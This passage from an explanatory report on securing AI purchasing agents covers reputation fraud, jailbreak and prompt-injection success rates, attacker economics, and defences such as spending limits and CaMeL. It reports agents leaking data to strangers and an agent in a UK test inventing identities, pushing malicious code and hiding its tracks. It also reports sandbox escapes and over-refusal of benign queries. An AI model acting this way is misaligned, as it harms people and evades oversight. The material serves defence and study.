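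AgentValve's limit also applies only at any one moment. If a seller's customers don't notice a fraud before the deadline, the system releases the trust and the seller can cheat again. The café might not discover for three weeks that its cups leak. A longer deadline would give buyers more time to complain but would also tie up trust that honest sellers need.

### When the identities are genuine

Even if every agent belonged to a different, correctly identified person, a seller could still deliver a hundred $50 orders perfectly and then disappear with a $3,000 payment. The earlier ratings would be honest, but based only on small orders. A reputation deters cheating only while the future profit it brings exceeds what the seller can steal today. A seller who plans to retire or is about to go bankrupt has little future profit to lose.

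A fraudster could also buy an agent that somebody else ran honestly for a year, because an ERC-8004 agent is a transferable token and its ratings stay attached to it. Customers would need to check when the agent last changed owner and give less weight to earlier ratings.

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) simulated a related attack with 100 agents that offered five kinds of work. The attackers built a strong reputation by writing good code, then moved to reviewing code for security flaws and did it badly. The attacks succeeded 37.6% of the time when each agent had a single score for all kinds of work, but only 21.8% of the time when buyers ignored reputation and chose at random, so the single score did more harm than good. Keeping a separate score for each kind of work lowered the success rate to 21.6%, about the same as choosing at random.

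The researchers' own method reduced it to 2.9%. It limits how much reputation carries over between different kinds of work and takes the deposits of agents caught cheating. But its false-positive rate was 54.9%, far too high for a system that confiscates money. The simulation also assumed that buyers could obtain verifiable evidence of fraud, which may be difficult for a bad security review. Some of the simulated attackers also used fake identities and colluded, so the figures don't isolate what happens when every identity is genuine.

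AgentValve limits this kind of fraud without having to predict it. The most a seller can take at one time is the amount satisfied customers have already paid it, plus any trust it received or bought at the start. A seller with $10,000 of good sales could therefore steal about $10,000. This stops a seller from using a few tiny orders to set up a huge theft, but the theft can still be profitable. The café owner would be safer paying half the price on delivery, if the seller agrees.

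Real customers can also give misleading ratings. Tomašev and colleagues describe a competitor that places genuine orders and falsely reports failures to drive a rival out of the market. They also point out that an agent may get a bad reputation for faithfully carrying out its principal's dishonest instructions. To correct the record, an auditor would first have to establish whether the agent or its principal was at fault.

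Penalising buyers for complaining reduces false complaints but also discourages true ones. In AgentValve, negative feedback destroys some of the buyer's own trust links, since these form part of the path to the seller. A malicious buyer therefore can't complain endlessly. But a café owner who reports losing $100 to a dishonest seller would also lose $100 of purchasing capacity, so an owner who cares only about future purchases has a reason not to report the loss.

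Reputation scores also favour established sellers, because buyers choose agents with long records and so make those records longer. A new supplier might offer better cups for 20% less and never receive an order. An established seller can let its quality slip a little, because a few poor ratings barely change an average based on thousands.

Records that don't carry over from one market to another add to this advantage. Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents that had ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation between the two sets of scores. Combining the records would help honest sellers move between markets, but it would also let sellers use cheap fake ratings from one blockchain on the others. A simpler remedy is for buyers to reserve some small orders for newcomers. If the café owner gives one napkin order in ten to an unrated seller, a bad choice costs at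 most $50, and a good supplier gets its first genuine rating.

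## Refusing harmful users and resisting deception

A seller with a genuine credential and good ratings can still lie to the café's agent, and whether the lie works depends on the agent's judgment. That judgment also protects other people from the agent's user. If a user tells an agent to run a fraud, the agent can refuse, and the company that provides it can close the user's account. These defences come mostly from the model's developer, so the café owner can influence them only by choosing a different model or provider.

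### Training a model to refuse

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model will continue almost any text it receives, harmful or not. Its developer then trains it on examples of good answers, including refusals of harmful requests. In a further stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, people or other models score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Answers that help with a crime get low scores, and so must refusals of harmless requests, or the model could score well by refusing everything.

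It is hard to make a model refuse more malicious requests without also making it refuse more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that in cybersecurity tests with coding agents, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also turned down more legitimate ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model helped with benign and dual-use security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, but refused malicious ones least often. Dual-use tasks, such as searching a program for weaknesses, can serve both defenders and attackers. The Opus 5.5 tests left out the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

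Some of these safeguards examine the model from outside. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, describes a two-stage system for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026. A first check looks for signs of misuse in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A separate classifier then makes the final decision on anything flagged. When the system blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead.

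Anthropic considers the cybersecurity safeguards on its own product, Fable 5, extremely difficult but not impossible to break. SecurityWeek reports that after a researcher claimed to have got past them, the company replied that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information already in public sources.

### Watching accounts and banning customers

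Refusals mostly depend on a single request or conversation. A provider can also look at what a customer does over several weeks, link accounts that seem to belong to the same group, and ban them all.

Anthropic ended the 2025 espionage campaign by banning the attackers' accounts. Anthropic says it noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and notifying the organisations affected. By then the attackers had broken into a small number of their targets. They had persuaded Claude to cooperate by posing as a security firm testing its clients' defences and by dividing the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

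The Record reports that in October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind one Russian and one Iranian influence campaign. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. A model has little reason to refuse a request to draft an opinion article, so the provider has to notice who is asking and what they do with the results.

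In both cases the bans came after the campaigns had begun to have an effect. Threat reports also can't show what share of misuse providers catch, since they leave out misuse they didn't detect. A banned customer can move to a competitor or, unless the provider checks identities, easily return under another name.

### Harmful work in harmless pieces

A fraudulent cup seller might ask an agent for a product page, a list of cafés and an invoice template. An honest seller needs all three, so no single request gives the agent a reason to refuse.

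Cisco measured a related weakness in 15 commercial models by comparing attacks in a single message with attacks that developed over a conversation. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* gives these success rates:

| Model | Single message | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
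| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) lists splitting up a task as one of five main strategies, along with others such as role-play and gradual escalation, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model. Attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded in 43.5% of conversations with its reasoning mode on, compared with 88.3% with it off. Cisco tested the models themselves, so its results provide little evidence about whether a provider would have noticed and banned the attackers.

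Newer models are harder to break but still not safe from persistent people. In a contest run by the security company Gray Swan from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages to a range of models, and 2.8% of the messages succeeded. The company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives rates from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants succeeded at all, but those who did averaged 133 successes each. A defence that stops most people can therefore fail often against the few who are good at this. These rates are per message, so they aren't comparable with Cisco's rates for conversations.

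A provider can recognise a plan spread across separate requests only if it has a record of them. The commentator thezvi notes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that customers who wanted to use Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Businesses with confidential data may not accept this. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* describes a planned alternative for them, in which the data stays in cloud storage that the customer controls. Neither arrangement helps if the customer splits the plan across several providers.

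### Dual-use requests and the cost of refusing

The right response to a dual-use request may depend on who is asking. Anthropic therefore offers one underlying model in two forms, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the problem to whoever checks the applications, and a freelance security tester may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

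When safeguards misfire, they obstruct legitimate users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* found that Fable 5, when it came out, passed the question "What is protein?" to a weaker model. The commentator thezvi estimated that about 5% of ordinary queries set off the safeguards. If each step of an agent's work had a 5% chance of interruption, a 100-step task would be interrupted about five times, although most agents do less sensitive work.

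Anthropic has since greatly reduced these errors. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5.1 then began to allow users to search for software vulnerabilities, though not to develop ways to exploit them. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are just as robust. If so, more than half of Fable 5.1's blocks inconvenienced users without making anyone safer.

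### Models that anyone can run

None of this screening applies to a self-hosted agent on an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters so that anyone can run it. The agent's owner can leave out any outside classifier and train the model further until it stops refusing. Developers do something similar for research. Anthropic tested a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training to see how well it could plan a covert influence campaign if it didn't refuse.

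Refusal training in open-weight models is still worthwhile, because many people will use a model without modifying it. But a determined criminal can remove the training, so the café has to assume that some sellers' agents will do whatever their owners want. The café's protection then depends on how its own agent treats parties it doesn't know.

### Agents that obey strangers

The clearest evidence on this comes from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), which used OpenClaw to set up six agents, four running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, a memory and its own virtual machine, where it could run commands without restriction. The agents communicated by email and on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers, acting as owners or strangers, tried to make them misbehave.

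The agents carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the request looked plainly harmful. One gave a stranger a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine, none of which concerned that person. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when it handed over the whole message. In a third case, an agent recognised a stranger posing as its owner in one conversation, then believed the same stranger in a new one and deleted the files that held its memory and instructions.

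Shapira and colleagues also describe five attacks that failed or partly failed. One agent refused to spread a malicious message to other agents, even when the message was disguised. Another refused to forge the sender of an email, and a third refused to alter stored emails. In the fourth attack, a researcher told two agents that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. Both rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking the owner's Discord account, and anyone who had stolen that account could have given the same confirmation.

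In the fifth, more encouraging case, a researcher asked two agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied. The agents later discussed the requests without being told to coordinate. The one that had refused warned the other that the researcher was probing both of them, and they agreed to be more careful. Sharing information this way could also spread a bad idea. In another case, an agent accepted rules from a document that a stranger could edit, and then shared the document with a second agent.

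The results show that agents can obey strangers even without sophisticated attacks, and this happened with both Claude and Kimi. The study wasn't designed to estimate failure rates, and the researchers didn't record every unsuccessful attempt. They also gave the agents unusually broad access on early-stage software, so the results don't show that agents usually obey strangers.

Better models would probably avoid some of these mistakes, such as handing over unrelated emails. The impostor is harder to deal with through judgment alone, because an agent can't tell from a message's text who wrote it. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's instructions. That works only on Discord, whereas a signed credential could identify the owner across several services.

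### How often prompt injections succeed

Strangers can also reach an agent through content it reads, without talking to it. By late 2026 the best models resist most of these prompt injections. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a Gray Swan benchmark with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, which cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. Gray Swan's December results come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and, for Kimi, from Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*:

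| Model | Published | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | August 2026 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open-weight) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

Gray Swan has revised its benchmark over time, so rows from different months may not be strictly comparable. However, the gap between the best commercial models and the two open-weight ones is too large for these revisions to explain. A café owner who runs an agent at home to keep invoices private might choose an open-weight model that almost any persistent attacker can redirect.

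OpenAI's later models also seem to have improved. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's figures, the model had a failure rate of 2.87% against injections hidden in outside content. OpenAI used a different test, so this doesn't show how much better GPT-6 Sol is than GPT-5.6 Sol. *GPT-Red* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses before release. It learned through self-play, in which an attacking model and a defending model improve by competing. OpenAI built it partly because its latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used tests.

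High scores on known attacks may not predict how well a model resists new ones. PromptArmor, a security company, says in *FrontierBreach* that its attacks work on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, but one working attack is enough to show that a model is vulnerable.

An agent's environment can matter as much as its model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment, VentureBeat reports. When the same model operated a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate only to 57.1%.

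Safeguards worked better with Opus 5. In a browser test, attacks succeeded 3.7% of the time against the model without added safeguards. After Anthropic added checks on what the model read and a classifier that reviewed risky actions before they took effect, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3% of scenarios, and real attackers can adapt once they have seen the defence.

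### Why low rates still matter

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Real attempts are not quite independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from November 2025 that show the difference:

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured |
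|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The measured rate rises more slowly, probably because a model that resists in a particular situation tends to keep resisting there. But an attack that succeeded only 5% of the time on the first try succeeded in most cases when the attacker could try a hundred times.

An attacker can also try many victims once each. A seller could put an injection on a product page that 10,000 shopping agents read. At the 0.2% success rate for a single attempt against Opus 5, it would redirect 20 of them on average. If each one paid $3,000, the seller would collect $60,000.

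The seller makes money as long as the expected gain from an attempt exceeds its cost. If an attempt costs one cent and there is $3,000 to steal, the success rate would have to fall below one in 300,000 to make the attack unprofitable, which is about 600 times lower than Opus 5's rate. If the owner limits the agent to $50 per unfamiliar seller, the rate only has to fall below one in 5,000. Better models and lower spending limits therefore work well together. Another approach is to keep untrusted text away from the decision to pay, so that an injection has less influence over it.

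The calculation leaves out the chance of getting caught. An injection that robs 20 customers may also leave traces with the other 9,980, and if their agents reported it, a marketplace could remove the page. An attacker might also test injections privately and use only the one that works best, which would raise the success rate. A benchmark average can't show which effect is larger.

### Counterparties that lie

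A seller can also deceive an agent without giving it instructions. Microsoft researchers examined both kinds of manipulation in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which customers' agents find businesses' agents, exchange messages and pay. Some businesses invented awards or large numbers of happy customers, and others used prompt injection.

Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these methods. Gemini 2.5 Flash was manipulated only by strong injections. Injections made GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, send every payment to the manipulative businesses. Fake awards and false claims of popularity also led the two smaller models to pay these businesses more.

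All the models in the main experiments also favoured the first proposal they received, so strongly that a fast reply had a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. This would help a dishonest seller, who can answer immediately because they have no stock to check. A simple remedy is for the café's software to wait an hour and then show the agent all the offers together, in random order.

*WOLF* (2025) tested whether agents can tell when others are lying, using a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf. In the game, a few players, the werewolves, secretly work against the rest, and everyone votes on whom to expel. After each statement, the speaker recorded whether the statement was honest, and the other agents judged whether it was deceptive. Across 100 games and 7,320 statements, the werewolves lied in 31% of their turns. When agents called a statement deceptive, they were right 71%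 to 73% of the time, but only about 52% of all their judgments were correct, which suggests that they missed many lies.

They got better at telling werewolves from villagers as the game went on. Average suspicion of the werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of ordinary villagers settled around 45%. The café's agent doesn't get several rounds with a new seller, but it can look up the company's registration or ask for a sample, while a Werewolf player has little to go on except what others say.

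Asking several agents for an opinion doesn't necessarily help if one of them is hostile. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) had groups of models debate questions and settle on an answer by majority. One persuasive member arguing for a wrong answer reduced the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Some of that loss would occur even if the adversary convinced nobody, because it holds a vote that an honest agent would otherwise have. Suppose three honest agents are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. Their majority is right about 90% of the time. If an adversary that always votes for a wrong answer replaces one of them, the other two must both be right, which happens only 64% of the time. Persuasion adds to the damage by changing the honest agents' votes, and Amayuelas and colleagues found that the adversary's persuasiveness mattered.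 If the café's agent seeks a second opinion on a seller, it would do better to collect each answer before the agents it asks see one another's arguments.

These three studies used models from 2025 or earlier. Their successors clearly resist prompt injection better, so the worst results from *Magentic Marketplace* probably overstate what a hostile seller could do to a leading commercial model today. There is less reason to expect the same progress against lies. A model can learn to ignore commands from strangers, but "these cups are leakproof" is not a command, and an honest seller would write the same sentence. The agent needs evidence from somebody other than the seller to find out whether it is true.

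### When the agent itself attacks

In July 2026 an agent attacked real people, though nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had set agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network, in 122 runs across seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* says agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in ten of the runs.

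In the most serious case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer still refused to approve the code. The agent also planted prompt injections for other people's coding assistants, and left accounts and instructions that agents in later runs found and used. AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted.

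Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference is suggestive, but the runs were not independent, because later ones built on what earlier ones had left behind. AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. The prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in some runs with correct instructions. It is unclear whether the agent understood that its targets were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent decided that GitHub was probably genuine, but the agent seems to have treated the developers as part of the test.

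Anthropic found two recurring problems when it investigated separate cybersecurity incidents involving its models. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI. If the same problems affected AISI's test, confusion about the setting would only partly explain what happened.

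Anthropic's own tests, as described by Help Net Security, suggest that newer Claude models overstep less often. The tests used more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox, and an agent could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But suspicion of being tested also appears more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

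Much of the screening described above looks for malicious humans. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* notes that AISI's own red team had spent over two years testing protections against people who deliberately elicit harm. In this case, the user was a government tester with a legitimate task, so a check on the user's identity or intentions would have found nothing wrong, and there was no malicious user for the threat of a ban to deter. The agent needed to accept the task but reject certain ways of completing it.

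Classifiers that examine an agent's actions might have stopped the attack, since they don't need to know the user's motives, but AISI had turned them off. The defences that worked didn't depend on motive either. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic and shut down the runs within about an hour. The maintainer rejected the code on its merits, and a member of the public, suspicious of a file, opened it in an isolated environment. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. It is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access so that containment doesn't depend on the model staying within its task.

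## Limiting what an agent is allowed to do

Even a good model will sometimes be deceived by a dishonest seller or follow an injected instruction. The defences in this section limit the damage when this happens. Most of them work in the software around the model, so they don't depend on the model's judgement.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into runnable software) that had permission to write to a system folder so that it could keep statistics there. The folder also held the billing records. A user who had no permission to change those records told the compiler to save its output under their file name, and the compiler overwrote them. Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a term the NCSC has since adapted for language models.

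The café's purchasing agent is in the same position. A seller can't charge the café's card, but the agent can. If text on the seller's page causes the agent to pay a second invoice, the payment goes out with the right card and valid credentials. Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by using the user's permissions when writing the user's output. An agent can't easily do this, because its model processes the owner's words and strangers' words as one stream of text. Designers can instead limit the agent's authority or track whose words led to each action.

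### Least privilege and isolation

Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies it to several decisions: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs a tool, what recipient or amount the agent may enter, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Permission to use a payment tool isn't specific enough, because an agent can use the same tool for an honest payment or a theft.

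Suppose a seller's page has persuaded the café's agent to send the seller its past invoices and to pay $3,000 into an unfamiliar account. Four common limits would have different effects:

| Limit | In the cup purchase | Invoices | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent has no access to the invoice folder | Safe | Not stopped, because the task needs the card |
| Isolation | The agent runs in a sandbox with only this task's files and a few network connections | Safe if they are outside the sandbox | Not stopped if the sandbox can reach the payment service |
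| Allowlist | The agent can message and pay only approved parties | Safe unless the seller is approved | Stopped if the account is not approved |
| Short-lived permission | The card works for ten minutes after the owner picks a seller | Not protected | Stopped at any other time |

An allowlist protects both, but it also stops the agent from buying from new sellers, and finding new sellers was the owner's reason for having it search.

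Permissions can be more dangerous in combination than alone. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) discusses the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. One proposed rule bars any agent from having all three at once. The café's purchasing agent has to read strangers' pages and write to sellers, so the owner should remove its access to private data. A second agent, without web access, could read the invoices, work out how many cups the café needs, and pass only that number to the purchasing agent.

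Organisations often grant far more access than a task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had excessive privileges. It also cites a test across 544 scenarios in which six of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that agents choose such tools more often after a tool temporarily fails. In such cases, instructions in the prompt helped only a little, but additional training helped substantially. Withholding a powerful tool is therefore safer than asking the agent not to use it.

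Blocking one tool may also leave another route open. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped the attempt. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can find another way. A limit on network connections is stronger than a ban on one tool in such cases, because it also covers routes nobody has thought of.

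### What a spending limit can cap

Suppose the café's card allows $200 per purchase, the agent can make ten purchases an hour, and the owner takes six hours to notice a fraud. The most an attacker can take is $200 × 10 × 6, or $12,000. Adding a daily limit of $1,000 cuts this to $1,000, however fast the agent buys. The details of the limit matter:

| Limits | Time to detection | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
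| $200 per purchase | 6 hours | $12,000 |
| $200 per purchase | 1 hour | $2,000 |
| $200 per purchase and $1,000 a day | 6 hours | $1,000 |
| The same, but the fraud runs past midnight | 6 hours | $2,000 |
| The same, but ten sub-agents each have their own daily limit | 6 hours on one day | $10,000 |

A spending limit over any 24-hour period would prevent an agent from spending one day's limit just before midnight and the next day's just after. A single limit on the card would cover the combined spending of all the sub-agents. The bank or payment service should enforce these limits, because a prompt injection can make the agent ignore a limit that exists only in its instructions.

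The $1,000 limit would also block the $3,000 cup order. The owner could approve that order separately, for one seller and one amount, and keep the $1,000 limit for everything else.

Payment limits don't stop an agent from making commitments on its owner's behalf. The agent in the Davos case did so without needing a payment card. To prevent this, an owner would have to stop the agent from accepting offers by itself, for example by letting it draft emails but not send them.

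Losses from leaked data have no comparable cap. One message can contain the café's whole customer list, and stopping the agent six hours later doesn't retrieve the copies. The loss depends mainly on what the agent could read. Reid and colleagues describe a way to reduce what the agent can read by giving it placeholders such as "customer ID", while separate software fills in the real values that the recipient is allowed to see. The café's address could then reach the seller's delivery form without passing through the model.

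### Separating instructions from data

CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps strangers' text away from the part of the agent that decides what to do. It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide an agent's work between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain the design and extend it. The cup purchase would run as follows:

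1. A planning model receives the owner's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no text from sellers. It writes a short program that collects three quotes, extracts the prices, chooses the cheapest quote under $3,000 and pays.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a price from a quote, the interpreter passes the quote to a second, quarantined model. This model can read untrusted text but has no tools. It returns only the value that the program requested.
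4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Values computed from labelled ones inherit their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their labels against a security policy, then allows or refuses the call.

If a quote contains an instruction to email the invoices to the seller, the quarantined model may try to follow it. But that model can't send email, and the program has no line that sends it. The injection can only change the value the model returns, such as the price or the seller's account number.

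The policy has to deal with false values. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that forbids any payment whose recipient or amount came from an untrusted source. This rule would stop the café's agent from buying anything from a stranger, because the seller supplies both the price and the account number. A workable rule might accept any price up to $3,000 and take the account number from a marketplace that the owner trusts. The seller could still overcharge within the limit or lie about the cups.

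A seller can also influence which part of the plan runs. If the program tries a second seller when the first has no stock, a false stock report can change who gets the order. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this "branch steering". CaMeL permits it because the planning model wrote both branches before any untrusted text came in.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) identifies a gap in how CaMeL tracks data. Suppose a program sets "order" to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a seller's page contains a certain word. If the word is absent, CaMeL still labels "yes" as trusted, although the value depends on the seller's page. A single leak like this reveals very little, and many security systems tolerate it, but it means CaMeL's guarantee has exceptions that a reviewer needs to understand.

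CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks the plan before any tool runs. It converts the program into a map of the paths it could take and uses a model checker to search all of them for rule violations. A rule might require the agent to confirm the seller's registration before paying. If some path skips this step, the planning model receives that path as feedback and tries again. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when the program reached the payment, perhaps after a long negotiation. CaMeLoT can't check values that aren't known yet, such as the final price, so it keeps CaMeL's checks at each tool call. It also simplifies loops, which can make it reject safe plans.

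### Handing work to other agents

The purchasing agent might ask one sub-agent to collect quotes and another to pay. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent should never pass on its full authority. It should give each sub-agent only the part that the sub-task needs:

| Agent | What it may do | What an attacker gains by taking control of it |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Buy cups for up to $3,000 and start sub-agents | Up to $3,000 |
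| Quote agent | Read sellers' pages and request quotes | The ability to supply false quotes |
| Payment agent | Make one payment of up to $2,800 to the chosen seller within ten minutes | One payment to that seller |

The quote agent reads the most untrusted text and has the fewest permissions. If it inherited the purchasing agent's permissions, a prompt injection on any seller's page could give an attacker access to the card.

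Narrowing each permission separately isn't enough. If the purchasing agent gives three sub-agents a limit of $3,000 each, none exceeds the original limit, but together they can spend $9,000, so they need a shared budget. Abilities can combine too, which is the subject of *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026). For example, if one agent can read invoices and another can email strangers, together they may leak invoice data, which neither could do alone.

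The confused deputy problem also arises between agents. Reid and colleagues describe an agent that lacks a permission and asks another agent, which has it, to act on its behalf. If the quote agent asks for a payment, the payment agent should check that the owner has authorised it and not trust the request just because it came from a fellow agent. Stopping an agent may also leave its sub-agents running. Reid and colleagues recommend passing a shutdown signal down the whole chain and giving each sub-agent a time limit in case the signal fails.

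Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that read the database and the agent that coordinated the work both handled the instruction safely as data. The coordinator then included the instruction in its request to a third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The third agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

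Multi-CaMeL divides each request into an instruction and a set of values. The interpreter doesn't allow anything derived from a tool's output in the instruction. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the instruction, and the agent's program can use the values later. An applicant's summary can therefore reach the right person without being treated as a command.

Multi-CaMeL applies to agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each sub-agent takes orders from one parent. The café's agent and the seller's agent are equals with different principals, an arrangement that Peters-Gill and colleagues leave for future work. The café's agent could treat everything from the seller as data, but then it could respond only to situations its plan already covered, which would seriously restrict it in a negotiation.

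### Security gained and tasks lost

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models, with 949 injected tasks for each model and setting. The figures show how often the attacks succeeded:

| Model | Without CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
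| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The average improvement comes mostly from two older models. GPT-5.5 had no room to improve on this test, though the researchers warn that stronger attacks adapted to the model might succeed. CaMeL's advantage is that it limits what an injection can do even if the model follows it.

On a separate benchmark of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced success by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models. These tests did not include security policies such as the payment rule, which would probably block some additional legitimate tasks.

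Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its whole program before it saw any data. If a seller turns out to have a minimum order of 25,000 cups, an ordinary agent can ask for an exception or suggest a shared delivery with another café. A CaMeL agent can do this only if its program already covers that case. Stronger models anticipate more cases, which may explain why they lose fewer tasks.

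### Authority that grows with an agent's record

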